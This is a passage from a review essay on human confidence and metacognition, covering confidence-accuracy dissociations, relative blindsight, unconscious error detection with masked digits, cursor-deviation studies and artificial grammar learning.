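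People sometimes adjust for noise, as Denison and colleagues showed in 2018, but a partial adjustment is still enough to produce a dissociation between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the observer should use thresholds of 1 and 2 for her two sets of gratings but uses 1.2 and 1.8, which are closer together. She will be confident on 29 per cent of trials with the first set and 43 per cent with the second. In 2021, Rahnev found that thresholds moved towards each other in this way when low-noise and high-noise stimuli were mixed in one session. Accuracy and response times were the same for both kinds of stimuli, but confidence differed greatly.

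The best support for variance neglect comes from artificial neural networks. Shekhar and Rahnev could inspect the networks' internal evidence directly and found that it became more variable with stronger stimuli. Nobody can yet inspect a person's internal evidence this way, so the case for variance neglect in humans depends on how well models fit the data.

One result also suggests that variance neglect is not a full explanation. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues, 2020) asked people to choose the circle with the most dots or the one with the fewest, depending on the task. A larger total number of dots made people slightly more confident when choosing the most and much less confident when choosing the fewest. If more dots only made the evidence noisier, confidence should have risen in both tasks. The result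 makes more sense if people look for evidence that supports their choice, because a small number of dots supports choosing a circle as the one with the fewest.

### Attention and the edge of vision

Variance neglect could also explain why attention sometimes improves performance without making people more confident. Suppose that inattention leaves the observer's averages at −0.5 and +0.5 but raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. Her accuracy falls from 69 to 63 per cent. If her confidence threshold stays at 1, more of the evidence exceeds it, and she is confident on 53 per cent of trials instead of 38.

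In 2008 Wilimzig and colleagues gave people a cue indicating which grating they would probably have to judge. People judged the cued gratings more accurately than the others, but not more confidently. Later results have been mixed. Rahnev cites two studies in which attention raised confidence more than accuracy, and one in which it affected both about equally.

In 2025, Tian, Maniscalco and colleagues reported the results of an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with opposing views agree on a joint test. They concluded that attention increases the visibility of a stimulus more than it increases accuracy. They did not ask for confidence ratings, and we cannot infer the effect on confidence from the effect on visibility, because people can report confidence in an answer more readily than they report seeing the stimulus.

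Findings about peripheral vision are just as mixed. People are more willing to say that something is present at the edge of their vision, which may help to explain why the whole visual field seems rich in detail. Odegaard and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were overconfident about crowded stimuli there. Pruitt and colleagues then found no gap between confidence and accuracy 10 to 40 degrees from the centre of gaze, while Toscani and colleagues found underconfidence. In the most recent experiment that Rahnev reviews, by Sharvashidze and colleagues (2025), people were overconfident when they sorted scenes into categories, a task chosen to suit peripheral vision. Whether people are overconfident or underconfident may well depend on the stimuli and the task.

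### Relative blindsight

The dissociation that researchers most often connect with consciousness involves reports of seeing rather than confidence. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, Lau and Passingham (2006) wanted to compare conditions that differed in awareness but not in performance. They used metacontrast masking, in which the mask surrounds the target's location instead of covering it. With this kind of mask, performance does not simply improve as the delay between target and mask grows. This let them find a short and a longer delay at which healthy people discriminated the targets equally well but reported seeing them more often at the longer one.

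The name compares this result with blindsight, but the conditions differed only in the degree of reported awareness, and the result does not show that anyone identified a target without any awareness of it. Brain scans showed more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in the condition where people reported seeing the target more often. Because performance was equal in both conditions, Lau and Passingham could link that activity to awareness rather than to doing the task well.

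Their conclusion depends on performance having really been matched. Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight* to test whether response bias could produce the effect. The effect disappeared when they measured performance with a two-alternative forced choice free of such bias. If a difference in criterion had hidden a difference in sensitivity, people may have reported seeing more at the longer gap because they did see more.

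Maniscalco and Lau replicated the difference in visibility in 2016, but researchers still dispute whether the two conditions give people equal information about the target.

### Extra options, earlier trials and false feedback

Confidence and accuracy can dissociate even when the evidence a person needs for a choice stays the same. In 2023 Comay and colleagues asked people which of two or three shapes had the largest area. The third shape was so small that people almost never chose it. Adding it did not change accuracy, but it made people more confident as long as the two larger shapes were close in size.

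However, people can be less confident when they have more options. In a 2024 experiment by Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, people judged which colour had the most dots. They were more accurate but less confident with five colours at, for example, 100, 80, 30, 30 and 30 dots than with three at 100, 80 and 60. The same pattern appeared when the number of colours stayed at three, with people more accurate but less confident at 98, 72 and 72 dots than at 98, 84 and 48.

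Confidence also carries over from one trial to the next. Rahnev and colleagues (2015) made one trial easier and found that people were then more confident, but no more accurate, on the following trial, even when the task was different. In a 2018 experiment by Spence and colleagues, people compared the brightness of two sets of moving dots. When the dots moved in a wider range of directions, people were less confident but no less accurate, although the motion was irrelevant to the brightness judgement.

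People's beliefs about their own ability have a similar effect. During training, Van Marcke and colleagues (2024) falsely told one group that they had done better than others, and another group that they had done worse. The feedback changed people's confidence in a later test but not their accuracy. People who trust bad feedback have reason to be less confident, so their confidence can change independently of their accuracy even when they evaluate their answers rationally.

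People also rely on fluency, the feeling that something is easy to process. They expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, although print size barely affects recall. Such cues may matter more outside the laboratory, where there are more of them. Shekhar, Cleeremans and Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence in naturalistic decision making*, had 57 people watch 195 clips from 30 films, type answers to questions about them and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The number of people on screen, the number of earlier clips from the same film and whether those clips had come in the right order all affected confidence but not accuracy. A second experiment, with 58 people and three answers to choose from, replicated these results except for the effect of clip order.

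Confidence still tracked accuracy unusually well in these experiments. The average trial-by-trial correlation between them was 0.52 in the first experiment and 0.48 in the second, while in standard two-choice tasks it rarely exceeds 0.3. Confidence can therefore respond to cues that don't improve accuracy and still predict well which answers are right.

### Stimulating the brain

Researchers can also change confidence by intervening in the brain. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses magnetic pulses to disturb activity in a small region. In 2012 Rahnev and colleagues applied single pulses to the visual cortex and found that d′ fell while confidence rose. In 2014 Fetsch and colleagues saw the same combination in monkeys when they stimulated motion-sensitive areas with a small current. Both groups concluded that stimulation had added noise to the visual evidence. Variance neglect predicts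 this result, because noisier evidence leads to more errors but also crosses the threshold for confidence more often.

Stimulating the prefrontal cortex can change confidence without changing accuracy. In 2018, Shekhar and Rahnev found that three inhibitory pulses lowered confidence. In 2023, Xue and colleagues applied single pulses, which they presumed to be excitatory, to the same site and found that confidence rose.

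Average confidence could change only because a threshold moved, with no loss of information. Rounis and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2010. They applied a long series of pulses to the prefrontal cortex before the task and reported that people's visibility ratings then became worse at distinguishing correct answers from errors, although task performance did not decline. If this is right, self-evaluation depends on the prefrontal cortex in a way that the decision does not.

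Bor and colleagues tried to replicate the result in 2017 and found no impairment in two experiments. They had excluded people whose rates were too extreme for a stable estimate of meta-d′. When they included them, an impairment appeared, but they regarded it as an artefact. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters replied in 2018 that excluding such people did not reduce false positives in simulations, and that the data as a whole favoured the original finding. According to Rahnev, suppressing prefrontal activity before a task has often affected the trial-to-trial link between confidence and accuracy, typically without changing the average of either. The effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is too weak to base a theory of awareness on.

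In 2016, Cortese and colleagues changed people's confidence without brain stimulation. They used brain scans to find patterns of frontal and parietal activity that went with high or low confidence, then rewarded people for producing one pattern or the other. Confidence rose or fell accordingly, but accuracy did not change. Further analyses suggested that people had not simply changed how they used the rating scale.

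### One channel, two channels or two stages

These results raise the question of whether confidence and decisions use the same information. In 2016, Maniscalco and Lau compared three families of models using visibility ratings from the masking experiment in the work on relative blindsight. The models apply to confidence in the same way.

| Model family | What the rating uses | How the average rating can change at equal accuracy | Whether the rating can have less information than the decision |
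|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-channel** | The same evidence as the decision | The thresholds move, or the scatter of the evidence changes along with the averages | No, as long as the thresholds are steady |
| **Dual-channel** | At least partly separate evidence | The evidence for the rating changes and the evidence for the decision does not | Yes, because some evidence never reaches the rating |
| **Hierarchical** | A later assessment of the evidence behind the decision | The later stage changes | Yes, because the later stage can lose information or add noise |

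Even the simplest models, those with a single channel, can explain many dissociations between confidence and accuracy. The observer with two sets of gratings is one example. But single-channel models cannot easily explain an M-ratio well below 1, and most people's M-ratios are below 1.

When confidence tracks accuracy poorly within a single condition, the usual explanation is metacognitive noise, such as unsteady thresholds for confidence. Rahnev points out that such noise mostly averages out over many trials, so it does not normally make people more confident in one condition than in another. He wants to reserve the term "metacognitive inefficiency" for the problem within a single condition and treat dissociations between conditions as a separate problem.

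Only the dual-channel family of models includes evidence that helps the decision but never reaches the confidence rating. A small calculation shows that a low M-ratio does not point to that family, which limits its usefulness for studying consciousness.

Suppose that two independent streams of evidence, a and b, each have a d′ of 1, and that the decision uses their average, y = (a + b)/2. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the decision has a d′ of about 1.41. The confidence rating uses only stream a. Someone might describe stream b as unconscious. But a can also be written as

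a = y + (a − b)/2

The second term averages zero and, if the noise in both streams follows bell curves with the same standard deviation, it is independent of y. The value a is then exactly what a later stage would have if it received all the evidence behind the decision and then added random noise. The two descriptions predict the same answers and the same ratings on every kind of trial, so an experimenter could not determine from any number of trials in this condition whether half of the evidence had bypassed the rating or all of it had arrived in a noisier form.

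Researchers can only separate the model families by varying the conditions and checking which model explains all of the data with the fewest adjustments. Maniscalco and Lau did this and found that hierarchical models did best. These models describe how one noisy number depends on another. They do not require the later stage to make perception conscious, as some higher-order theories claim it does.

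### Gaps with visible stimuli

Most of these dissociations occurred with stimuli that people could plainly see. The students in Koizumi's study averaged a d′ of about 1.7, which is roughly 80 per cent correct, and the people who watched film clips could describe what was in them. Rahnev mentions only one study, by Vlassova and colleagues, that explains a dissociation by unconscious information, and he notes that it has not yet been replicated.

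When people do better in one condition than in another but are no more confident, it doesn't follow that the additional information was unconscious. People were more accurate about Wilimzig's cued gratings without being more confident, but nothing about that result suggests that they used unconscious information. Less scatter in the evidence, with an unchanged threshold for confidence, would be enough to explain it.

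A difference between conditions does not show that confidence fails to track accuracy from trial to trial either, and inference (a) needs that to be true. The observer who is too sure of her second set of gratings is still right more often when she is confident than when she is not. A researcher who takes a gap between confidence and accuracy as evidence of unconscious information must first rule out a change in thresholds, in the noisiness of the evidence or in the surrounding cues as the cause.

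## Can people tell whether they were right about something they did not see?

A direct test of unconscious metacognition requires people, on every trial, to make a decision about the stimulus, report whether they saw it, and judge whether their decision was right. If, on trials where they say they saw nothing, they can still judge better than chance whether they were right, that casts doubt on inference (b).

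*Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection* (Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known experiments on this question. In *Working Memory and Consciousness* (2018), Persuh, LaRock and Berger treat these experiments as strong evidence that people can make metacognitive judgements unconsciously. Michel, who defends using confidence to assess consciousness, concedes that the experiments raise a serious problem for his view.

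### Masked digits and three questions

On five sixths of the trials, a digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) appeared for 16 milliseconds above or below the centre of a screen. A mask of four letters surrounded the digit's location 16, 33, 50, 66 or 100 milliseconds after the digit first appeared. On the other trials, the mask appeared without a digit. Participants pressed one key if the digit was smaller than 5 and another if it was larger. At least half a second later, they chose between "seen" and "unseen", and then between "correct" and "error", with no time limit.

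Charles and colleagues analysed 13 people in each of two experiments. In one, people heard an unpleasant sound whenever they took longer than 550 milliseconds to answer the question about the digit. In the other, they only had to answer as quickly as they could without losing accuracy.

In the speeded experiment, people's answers about unseen digits were at chance however long the mask was delayed. But their meta-d′ on those trials was above zero, so their "correct" and "error" judgements carried some information about which answers were right. Without the time pressure, both the answers and the judgements were above chance when the mask came after 33 or 50 milliseconds.

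At those two delays, people called 66 per cent of their correct answers "correct" in the speeded experiment and 73 per cent in the other. These percentages are weak evidence by themselves, since people could produce them just by tending to say "correct". Meta-d′ is better evidence. Charles and colleagues calculated it separately for each delay, which avoids the inflation caused by mixing levels of difficulty.

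Still, the evidence is weak at some delays. Each person saw only about 100 digits at each delay, and only the unseen ones counted. In the speeded experiment, the p-values for meta-d′ were 0.032, 0.043 and 0.003 at delays of 16, 33 and 50 milliseconds. Only the last would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The result at 16 milliseconds is also odd, because people could not tell trials with a digit from trials without one at that delay. The paper's discussion describes them as lacking metacognitive ability there. The result at 50 milliseconds is much stronger, and it appeared again in the second experiment.

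The instructions also mattered. In a pilot study, most people pressed "error" on every unseen trial. Charles and colleagues therefore told later participants that they had a 50 per cent chance of being right even when they had seen nothing, and that they should guess. Someone who always presses "error" shows no sign of distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so the pilot data would have satisfied the zero-correlation criterion. With the new instructions, people's judgements in the same task were linked to their accuracy. The pilot result was therefore poor evidence that people had no information with which to judge their answers. But Charles and colleagues also accept that people may judge unseen stimuli above chance only when forced to choose.

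### Evidence that arrives after the answer

It seems impossible to know whether an answer is right without knowing anything about the question. The model behind meta-d′ has this implication because it assumes that the decision and the confidence judgement use the same evidence. In that model, if people's answers are at chance, their judgements of whether those answers are right must be too.

The usual explanation is that the brain goes on processing the stimulus after the person has responded. Suppose the time limit forces someone to press a key at random, and half a second later her evidence about the digit has a d′ of 1. If she then says "correct" when this evidence agrees with the key she pressed, and "error" when it disagrees, she will judge 69 per cent of her answers correctly, even though she chose them at random.

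Both Charles and colleagues and Michel accept this explanation, and the trials with visible digits support it. When the mask came latest, people who saw the digit got about 80 per cent of their answers right under time pressure and 96 per cent without it. But at that delay, in both experiments, about 97 per cent of their judgements about whether they had answered correctly were accurate. The people under time pressure evidently noticed most of their slips once they had more time.

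Michel adds that "guess" means the answer is as good as a coin toss, while "error" means the other answer now seems more likely. Someone who presses "larger" and then "error" has in effect changed her answer to "smaller". The question about errors therefore gave people a second attempt at the digit task, so doing well on it is weaker evidence of self-evaluation than it seems.

These two replies explain how meta-d′ could exceed d′, but not why the judgements were above chance on unseen trials, because the late evidence still came from a digit that people said they had not seen. The order of the questions does not explain much either. People reported visibility after the pause too, just before they judged their answers, so most of the late evidence was already available when they chose "unseen".

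The late evidence is also less needed to explain the results of the unhurried experiment, where people's answers about unseen digits were above chance. The paper's results section reports that meta-d′ was still higher than d′ there, but its discussion treats the two as equal. If they were equal, the judgements used about as much information as the answers, so no extra evidence is needed.

In a related study of rule learning, *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) found that confidence tracked accuracy in people whose decisions were no more accurate than chance. However, these people could see the stimuli and were unaware of the rules.

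### Cautious reports of seeing

To explain the unhurried experiment, Michel needs another reply: people may have said "unseen" about digits that they saw faintly.

They were cautious about saying "seen", and did so on only 3 or 4 per cent of trials without a digit. In signal detection terms, a rate of 3 per cent puts the threshold for "seen" 1.9 standard deviations above the average evidence on blank trials. If half of the digits at some delay pass this threshold, and the evidence varies by the same amount with and without a digit, the average digit that falls short still produces more evidence than 86 per cent of blank trials do. "Unseen" trials of this sort therefore differ greatly from trials on which nothing registered.

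The choice of digits adds to the problem, because the two smaller than 5 consist of straight strokes and the two larger than 5 have loops. A glimpse of a curve would therefore be enough to answer the question. The experimenters asked whether people had seen a number, so someone who glimpsed only part of a curve could honestly say "unseen", answer correctly and have a good idea that they were right.

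How much can caution explain? Take the observer from the earlier examples, who judges tilted gratings with a d′ of 1. Suppose that she says "seen" only when her evidence lies more than a distance of 1 from her criterion, and that she rates her confidence on a fine scale by that same distance. Sorting her trials by what she says about seeing gives these results:

| | Reported "unseen" | Reported "seen" |
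|---|---|---|
| **Share of trials** | 62% | 38% |
| **Correct answers** | 61% | 82% |
| **d′ on these trials alone** | 0.57 | 1.85 |
| **Area under the type 2 ROC curve** | 0.58 | 0.62 |

On her "unseen" trials, this observer does better than chance and tends to be more confident when she is right, although she has only one stream of evidence and a strict rule for saying "seen".

So caution about saying "seen" can produce the main finding of the unhurried experiment and, together with late evidence, the finding of the speeded one. This doesn't prove that it did, because people's threshold for saying "seen" might coincide with the point at which they start to see. Michel's reply is an alternative explanation that the experiments did not rule out. Settling the matter requires removing the criterion problem with tests in which people compare stimuli instead of deciding whether each one counts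 as seen.

### A brain wave that follows errors

Charles and colleagues thought they had evidence of a real boundary between seen and unseen trials. About 50 to 100 milliseconds after people press the wrong key, electrodes over the front and middle of the scalp record a more negative voltage than after a correct response. Psychologists call this difference the error-related negativity.

Two groups had already looked for the error-related negativity, a brain signal that follows mistakes, after errors about masked stimuli. Pavone and colleagues found it in 2009, but Woodman did not in 2010. Both had made the stimulus harder to see by changing the display, so the brain also received less information about the stimulus on unseen trials.

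Charles and colleagues could compare seen and unseen trials with identical displays. When the mask came after 50 milliseconds in the speeded experiment, the wave was clear on trials where people said "seen" and undetectable where they said "unseen". It was also missing from unseen trials in the unhurried experiment. Even the unseen trials on which people correctly judged whether their answer was right did not show the wave, so those judgements apparently did not rely on the process that produces it.

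The wave does not show that a person has noticed an error, because in other experiments it appeared when people looked the wrong way without realising it. Those people could see the target and knew where they were supposed to look. With masked digits, by contrast, people know which key they pressed but do not consciously see the digit that determines which key was right.

Charles and colleagues propose two mechanisms to explain their results. One is statistical and can work without consciousness, using the strength of the evidence for an answer to estimate how likely that answer is to be wrong. This makes people's judgements somewhat better than chance over many trials, but it cannot identify a particular error with any certainty.

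The other mechanism works only when people consciously see the stimulus, and it is all-or-none. Charles and colleagues explain it with a model in which a fast, unconscious route leads from the digit straight to a key press while a slower, conscious route determines which key the instructions require. Under time pressure, the fast route often responds first. If the slower route then selects the other key, the mismatch produces the brain wave and the person knows she made a mistake. When she doesn't see the digit, the slower route never selects a key, so there is nothing to compare with the key press.

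The statistical mechanism is again the distance from the criterion. The claim that a separate, all-or-none mechanism takes over on seen trials is more doubtful.

In the speeded experiment, people's answers about unseen digits were at chance, so there is no sign that their brains had worked out the right answer by the time they pressed the key. A brain without that information could not have produced an error signal under any theory. The unhurried experiment is a fairer test, but accuracy on unseen trials was only slightly above 50 per cent. A graded error signal would have been weak on those trials and, with 13 people, could easily have gone undetected. On seen trials, the wave was larger when the mask came later, which is some evidence that its strength depends on how much people know about the digit.

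Charles and colleagues also made magnetic recordings during their experiments. In the unhurried experiment, these showed a small, brief difference between errors and correct answers on unseen trials. It seemed to come from the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, while the main signal on seen trials came from further back. Charles and colleagues suggest that this activity may contribute to the unconscious judgements, although it ended long before people made them.

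### Reading the required answer from brain activity

The two-route model predicts that the brain represents the required key press only when the person sees the digit. Charles, King and Dehaene (2014) tested this in *Decoding the Dynamics of Action, Intention, and Error Detection* by training computer classifiers on recordings from the speeded experiment. Only six of the 13 people made enough errors with each hand for the analysis.

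The classifiers could identify where the digit had appeared and which key the person had pressed on both seen and unseen trials, but they could identify the correct key, and whether the person's answer was right, only on seen trials.

This fits the model, but in the same experiment people did better than chance at judging whether their answers on unseen trials were right. If that result is genuine, the brain must have had some information about the required key on those trials, because someone who knows which of two keys she pressed, and has some idea whether it was right, also has some idea which key was required. The information may have been too weak for the classifiers to detect, or it may have come too late, since they used only the first 800 milliseconds after the digit appeared.

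In 2017, Charles and other colleagues gave the digit task to people with schizophrenia, in whom the error-related wave is often weaker. The patients were worse than healthy volunteers at judging their answers on seen trials, but not on unseen ones. This result fits the idea that schizophrenia damages a conscious mechanism and spares an unconscious one. But a single mechanism could also produce it, because healthy people are already so close to chance on unseen trials that patients have little room to do worse.

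### Awareness and orientation

Jachs, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *On the independence of visual awareness and metacognition*, asked whether people evaluate their decisions better when they are aware of the stimulus. In three experiments, people judged the orientation of a grating, then reported their awareness of it and their confidence in the answer. The researchers compared "seen" trials with "unseen" ones, and trials on which people reported a brief glimpse with trials on which they reported no awareness.

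Awareness strongly affected how well people could judge the orientation but hardly affected their metacognitive sensitivity. Meta-d′ differed reliably between aware and unaware trials in only one of the three experiments, and the difference was small. Jachs and colleagues concluded that their results challenge the common view that metacognition is closely tied to awareness, as well as signal detection models in which the decision and the confidence rating use the same input.

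Michel finds the result suspicious because metacognitive sensitivity normally rises with task performance. He blames Jachs and colleagues' instructions to treat confidence as relative and to use the whole scale equally on aware and unaware trials. A person who saw a grating quite well, but less well than others she had called "seen", might then rate her confidence as low. After an "unseen" report, she might rate her confidence as high because she was less unsure of that answer than of her other "unseen" ones. Michel thinks this lowered metacognitive sensitivity on aware trials and raised it on unaware ones.

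This reply is partly convincing. An instruction can change how people use a scale, but it can't supply information they lack. If a person's high ratings on unaware trials go with correct answers more often than her low ratings do, she has some way of telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the instruction has only made her use it. Without the instruction, she might have rated every unaware trial a guess, like the people in the pilot study who always pressed "error", and nobody could have detected this ability.

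The instruction could more plausibly have lowered the scores on aware trials. Shekhar and Rahnev found that scores fall when people reserve high ratings for very strong evidence, and the instruction would have pushed people to do this on trials where they saw the grating well. But changes in how people use the scale usually have modest effects, and only a large effect would cancel the advantage of seeing the stimulus.

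Michel also objects that, because of the instruction, "guess" after an aware trial may express the same confidence as "sure" after an unaware one. That would invalidate a comparison of average confidence between aware and unaware trials, but it matters less for metacognitive sensitivity. Jachs and colleagues calculated sensitivity within each level of awareness, where "sure" still meant more confidence than "guess".

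There may be a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on a peculiar instruction. The cautious observer in the table above shows much the same pattern as the people in these experiments. From her "unseen" to her "seen" trials, d′ more than triples, while the area under her type 2 curve rises only from 0.58 to 0.62. Across all her trials, the area is 0.66, higher than for either set of trials alone.

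This happens because sorting trials by visibility puts most of the weak evidence in one group and most of the strong evidence in the other. Her answers are much more accurate in the group with strong evidence. But confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones only to the extent that the evidence varies, and it varies less within each group than across all trials, because her "seen" and "unseen" reports already capture part of the variation.

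This observer uses the same input for her answers, her confidence and her reports of seeing, so the pattern does not show that people use different inputs. Whether such a model would fit the actual ratings from the three experiments is a separate question. People's reports of seeing also depend on things irrelevant to the orientation, such as how bright the grating looked.

The example also counts against Michel's position. If sorting alone can hide most of the difference between aware and unaware trials, similar scores for the two are weak support for the claim that awareness makes no difference. A difference in scores would also do little to show an effect of awareness, because the two groups of trials differ in the strength of the evidence as well as in awareness.

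### Undetected movements of a cursor

People constantly correct their movements without noticing. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2023) asked in *Preserved Metacognition for Undetected Visuomotor Deviations* whether people can still judge how well they are monitoring their movements.

Thirty-one people lay in a brain scanner and used a joystick to move a cursor in a straight line to a target, which took about two seconds. On most trials the computer rotated the cursor's path to the left or right. Participants steered it back to the target whether or not they noticed the rotation. They then said whether the path had deviated and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5.

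An earlier version, *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* (2021), reports that the rotation averaged about 20 degrees and that people detected it on 67 per cent of the trials where it occurred. Their M-ratio was 0.99 when they answered "yes" and 0.96 when they answered "no", so their confidence reflected nearly all the information behind their answers, even when they said there had been no rotation. They were less confident in a "no" when they had missed a rotation (3.69 on average) than when there had been none (4.63).

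The published article describes this as equal metacognitive efficiency for aware and unaware deviations. But "unaware" here means only that the person answered "no", and the confidence rating is about that same answer. Unlike the experiments with digits and gratings, this one had no separate question about awareness.

That makes the result much less surprising. Someone who felt a slight pull on the cursor, decided it was probably her own unsteady hand and answered "no, but I'm not sure" would count as unaware of the deviation, and her low confidence would be well founded. An observer with a single stream of evidence behaves this way, because her least certain "no" answers are those closest to the threshold for "yes". The study is therefore weak evidence about people who sense no deviation at all.

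In purely visual tasks, people's confidence usually separates right from wrong answers less well when they say a stimulus was absent than when they say it was present. Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2021), in *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, explored whether this happens because the evidence varies more when a stimulus is present. Pereira and colleagues found no such gap, and suggest this may be because the variability of the evidence differed less between their two kinds of trial.

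Pereira and colleagues also found that people must have used something besides what they saw on the screen. The greatest distance between the cursor and the straight path to the target predicted their answers best. But if they had relied on that distance alone, with the same rate of false alarms, they would have detected only 42 per cent of the deviations instead of 67. Their confidence also depended on some further source of information. Pereira and colleagues think that people compared where the cursor went with where their motor commands should have sent it. Few people could describe such a comparison, so they may have been conscious of their doubt but not of all the grounds for it. However, the experiment did not test whether participants were aware of the comparison.

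*Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence* (2025) reports a related effect in people whose reaches for a target gradually adapted to misleading visual feedback. The mismatch between the feedback and the direction of the reach lowered their confidence, even when they were rating only how well they knew where their hand had gone, regardless of its distance from the target. However, lower average confidence does not show that people could tell their better judgements from their worse ones.

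### Suppressed images and brain activity after a choice

Liang Shan and colleagues recently looked for unconscious metacognition in the brain alone. Their article, *Subconscious information elicits distinct metacognition following Active Decision-Making*, appeared in *Biomedical Signal Processing and Control*. Fundação Bial, which funded the work, describes it in *What is the role of non-conscious information in decision evaluation?* (2026).

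The 35 participants either made choices or only watched. The experimenters used continuous flash suppression, in which a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye keeps an image shown to the other eye out of awareness. The image was visible in some trials, suppressed in others and absent in the rest, and 64 electrodes recorded brain activity throughout.

People behaved the same way whether or not there was a suppressed image, and their average brain responses did not differ either. A more sensitive analysis, using classifiers trained on the pattern of activity across electrodes, found differences after the decision. Shan and colleagues conclude that subconscious information triggers a distinct metacognitive process.

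That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Neither the abstract nor the foundation's account mentions any measure of whether people's evaluations of their choices tracked accuracy. Activity after a decision could be a lingering response to the image or preparation for the next trial, rather than an evaluation of the decision.

Michel distinguishes what a person perceives from what her visual system merely registers. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond differently depending on which eye a signal came from, yet people can't learn to tell which eye it was even after weeks of training. A classifier might well recover that information from the cells, but the person would still not have it. So when suppressed images leave behaviour unchanged, a difference in brain activity shows at most that the brain registered them.

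### Experiments that could decide

Michel proposes a change to each task and predicts what would happen if his replies are right. In the digit task, people would give their answer and their confidence at the same moment, with options such as "higher than 5, guess", leaving no time for late evidence to improve the confidence rating. He predicts that confidence would then track accuracy much less on unseen trials. In the grating task, people would say "guess" whenever their answer seemed no better than a coin toss, whatever they reported about awareness. He predicts that awareness would then make a clear difference to metacognitive sensitivity.

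The experiment with simultaneous answers would be a good test of the reply about late evidence. If confidence still tracked accuracy on unseen trials, that reply would fail. If it no longer did, late evidence would have been responsible for the original tracking, but that evidence might still have been unconscious.

The proposed change to the grating task is less promising. People might call every unaware trial a guess, and the experimenter then couldn't tell whether they lacked information or were reluctant to use it.

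Comparisons would avoid this problem. After two trials, a person could say which of her answers was more likely to be right. In a separate test, she could say which of two displays, one with a digit and one without, looked more as if it contained something. If she did no better than chance at comparing the displays but could still tell which of her answers was more likely to be right, it would be hard to argue that she had seen the digits faintly and been too cautious to say so.

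Some researchers would count even this person as conscious of the digits. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau (2015) count people as aware of a target if their assessments of their own answers can distinguish it from no target. They accept that, under this definition, a hunch with no visual quality is conscious if it tracks what the visual system is doing. Someone who could tell her good answers about digits from her answers about blanks would therefore be aware of the digits, even if she said she had not seen them.

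## Can confidence draw on knowledge a person cannot state?

Implicit learning experiments show people the stimuli but not the rules behind them, whereas masking experiments hide the stimuli themselves. People study some examples, then judge new ones better than chance without being able to say how. If their confidence is higher when they are right than when they are wrong, it may be drawing on knowledge they cannot state.

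### Learning an artificial grammar

Arthur Reber introduced the standard task in 1967. An experimenter devises an artificial grammar, which is a set of rules for the order of letters, and uses it to generate strings. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* prints five strings from one such grammar: XMXRTTVTM, VTTVTRM, XMMXRVM, VTVTM and XXRVTM. They look random, but a few simple rules would produce all five:

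1. Begin with V, or with X followed by any number of Ms (or none) and then XR.
2. Add any number of Ts (or none), then V.
3. End with M, TM or TRM.

Participants memorise a series of strings in what they take to be a memory test. The experimenter then tells them that the letters followed rules, without showing them the rules, and asks them to sort new strings into those that obey the rules and those that don't. By the rules above, VTTVTM is grammatical and VTRTVM is not, although both start with VT and end with M. According to Dienes and Perner, Reber's participants typically sorted 60 to 70 per cent of new strings correctly but found it hard to say what had guided them.

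Reber concluded that participants' knowledge was unconscious. From 1984 onwards, critics objected that people may not mention knowledge they are unsure of, and may forget some of it before anyone asks. Collecting a confidence rating for every string partly meets this objection, because people who have only a vague idea can give a low rating instead of saying nothing. In 1992 Chan found that people were no more confident in their correct answers than in their errors. Dienes and colleagues reported a similar result under some conditions in 1995. *Unconscious knowledge* cites an experiment in which people were right about 65 per cent of the time when they said they were guessing, and their confidence was not reliably related to their accuracy.

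That 65 per cent is an average over only ten people, whose scores varied widely, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 51 and 79 per cent. A group this small could also easily fail to show a real link between confidence and accuracy.

It is also unclear whether people learn the rules. Someone who has memorised many strings containing TTV and VTM will find VTTVTM familiar, even if she has no representation of the grammar, conscious or unconscious. Many experiments indicate that people rely on such fragments. They can even sort strings in new letters, but they may do this by noticing patterns of repetition, since KPPKPS repeats its letters in the same places as VTTVTM. A person who can't state the experimenter's rules may therefore have learned something else.

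### Structural and judgement knowledge

In *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, Dienes and Scott distinguish a learner's structural knowledge from their judgement knowledge. Structural knowledge is knowledge of what makes strings grammatical, for example that T never follows X. A confidence rating concerns only judgement knowledge, which is the knowledge that a particular string is grammatical.

To find out about the first, experimenters ask people what each answer was based on. If the answers in a category are right more often than chance, the researchers classify the knowledge behind them as follows:

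| Basis the person gives | Judgement knowledge | Structural knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing** | Unconscious | Unconscious |
| **Intuition or familiarity** | Conscious | Unconscious |
| **Rules or recollection** | Conscious | Conscious |

Dienes and Scott found that unconscious structural knowledge could lead to both conscious and unconscious judgement knowledge. People whose judgement knowledge is conscious but whose structural knowledge is not resemble a native speaker who knows that a sentence is wrong but can't explain why.

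This classification still depends on self-report. Someone who has noticed that TTV keeps turning up might think this too trivial to call a rule and answer "intuition". Critics' objection to Reber's verbal reports therefore applies here too, though less strongly, because people give the basis for each answer straight away.

Scott and Dienes, in *The Conscious, the Unconscious, and Familiarity*, propose that confidence can track accuracy without conscious structural knowledge because people go by how familiar a string feels. Grammatical strings share more fragments and repetition patterns with the training strings, so on average they feel more familiar. A person calls a string grammatical if it feels more familiar than the average test string, and she is more confident the further its familiarity is from that average. If the average is 50 on a scale of 100, she will be surer about a string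 that scores 80 than about one that scores 53.

She also needs some idea of where the average lies. After three test strings she can't tell whether 80 is unusually high, so she may choose correctly but feel that she is guessing. After 30 strings, the same 80 can support a confident answer. Scott and Dienes call this process calibration.

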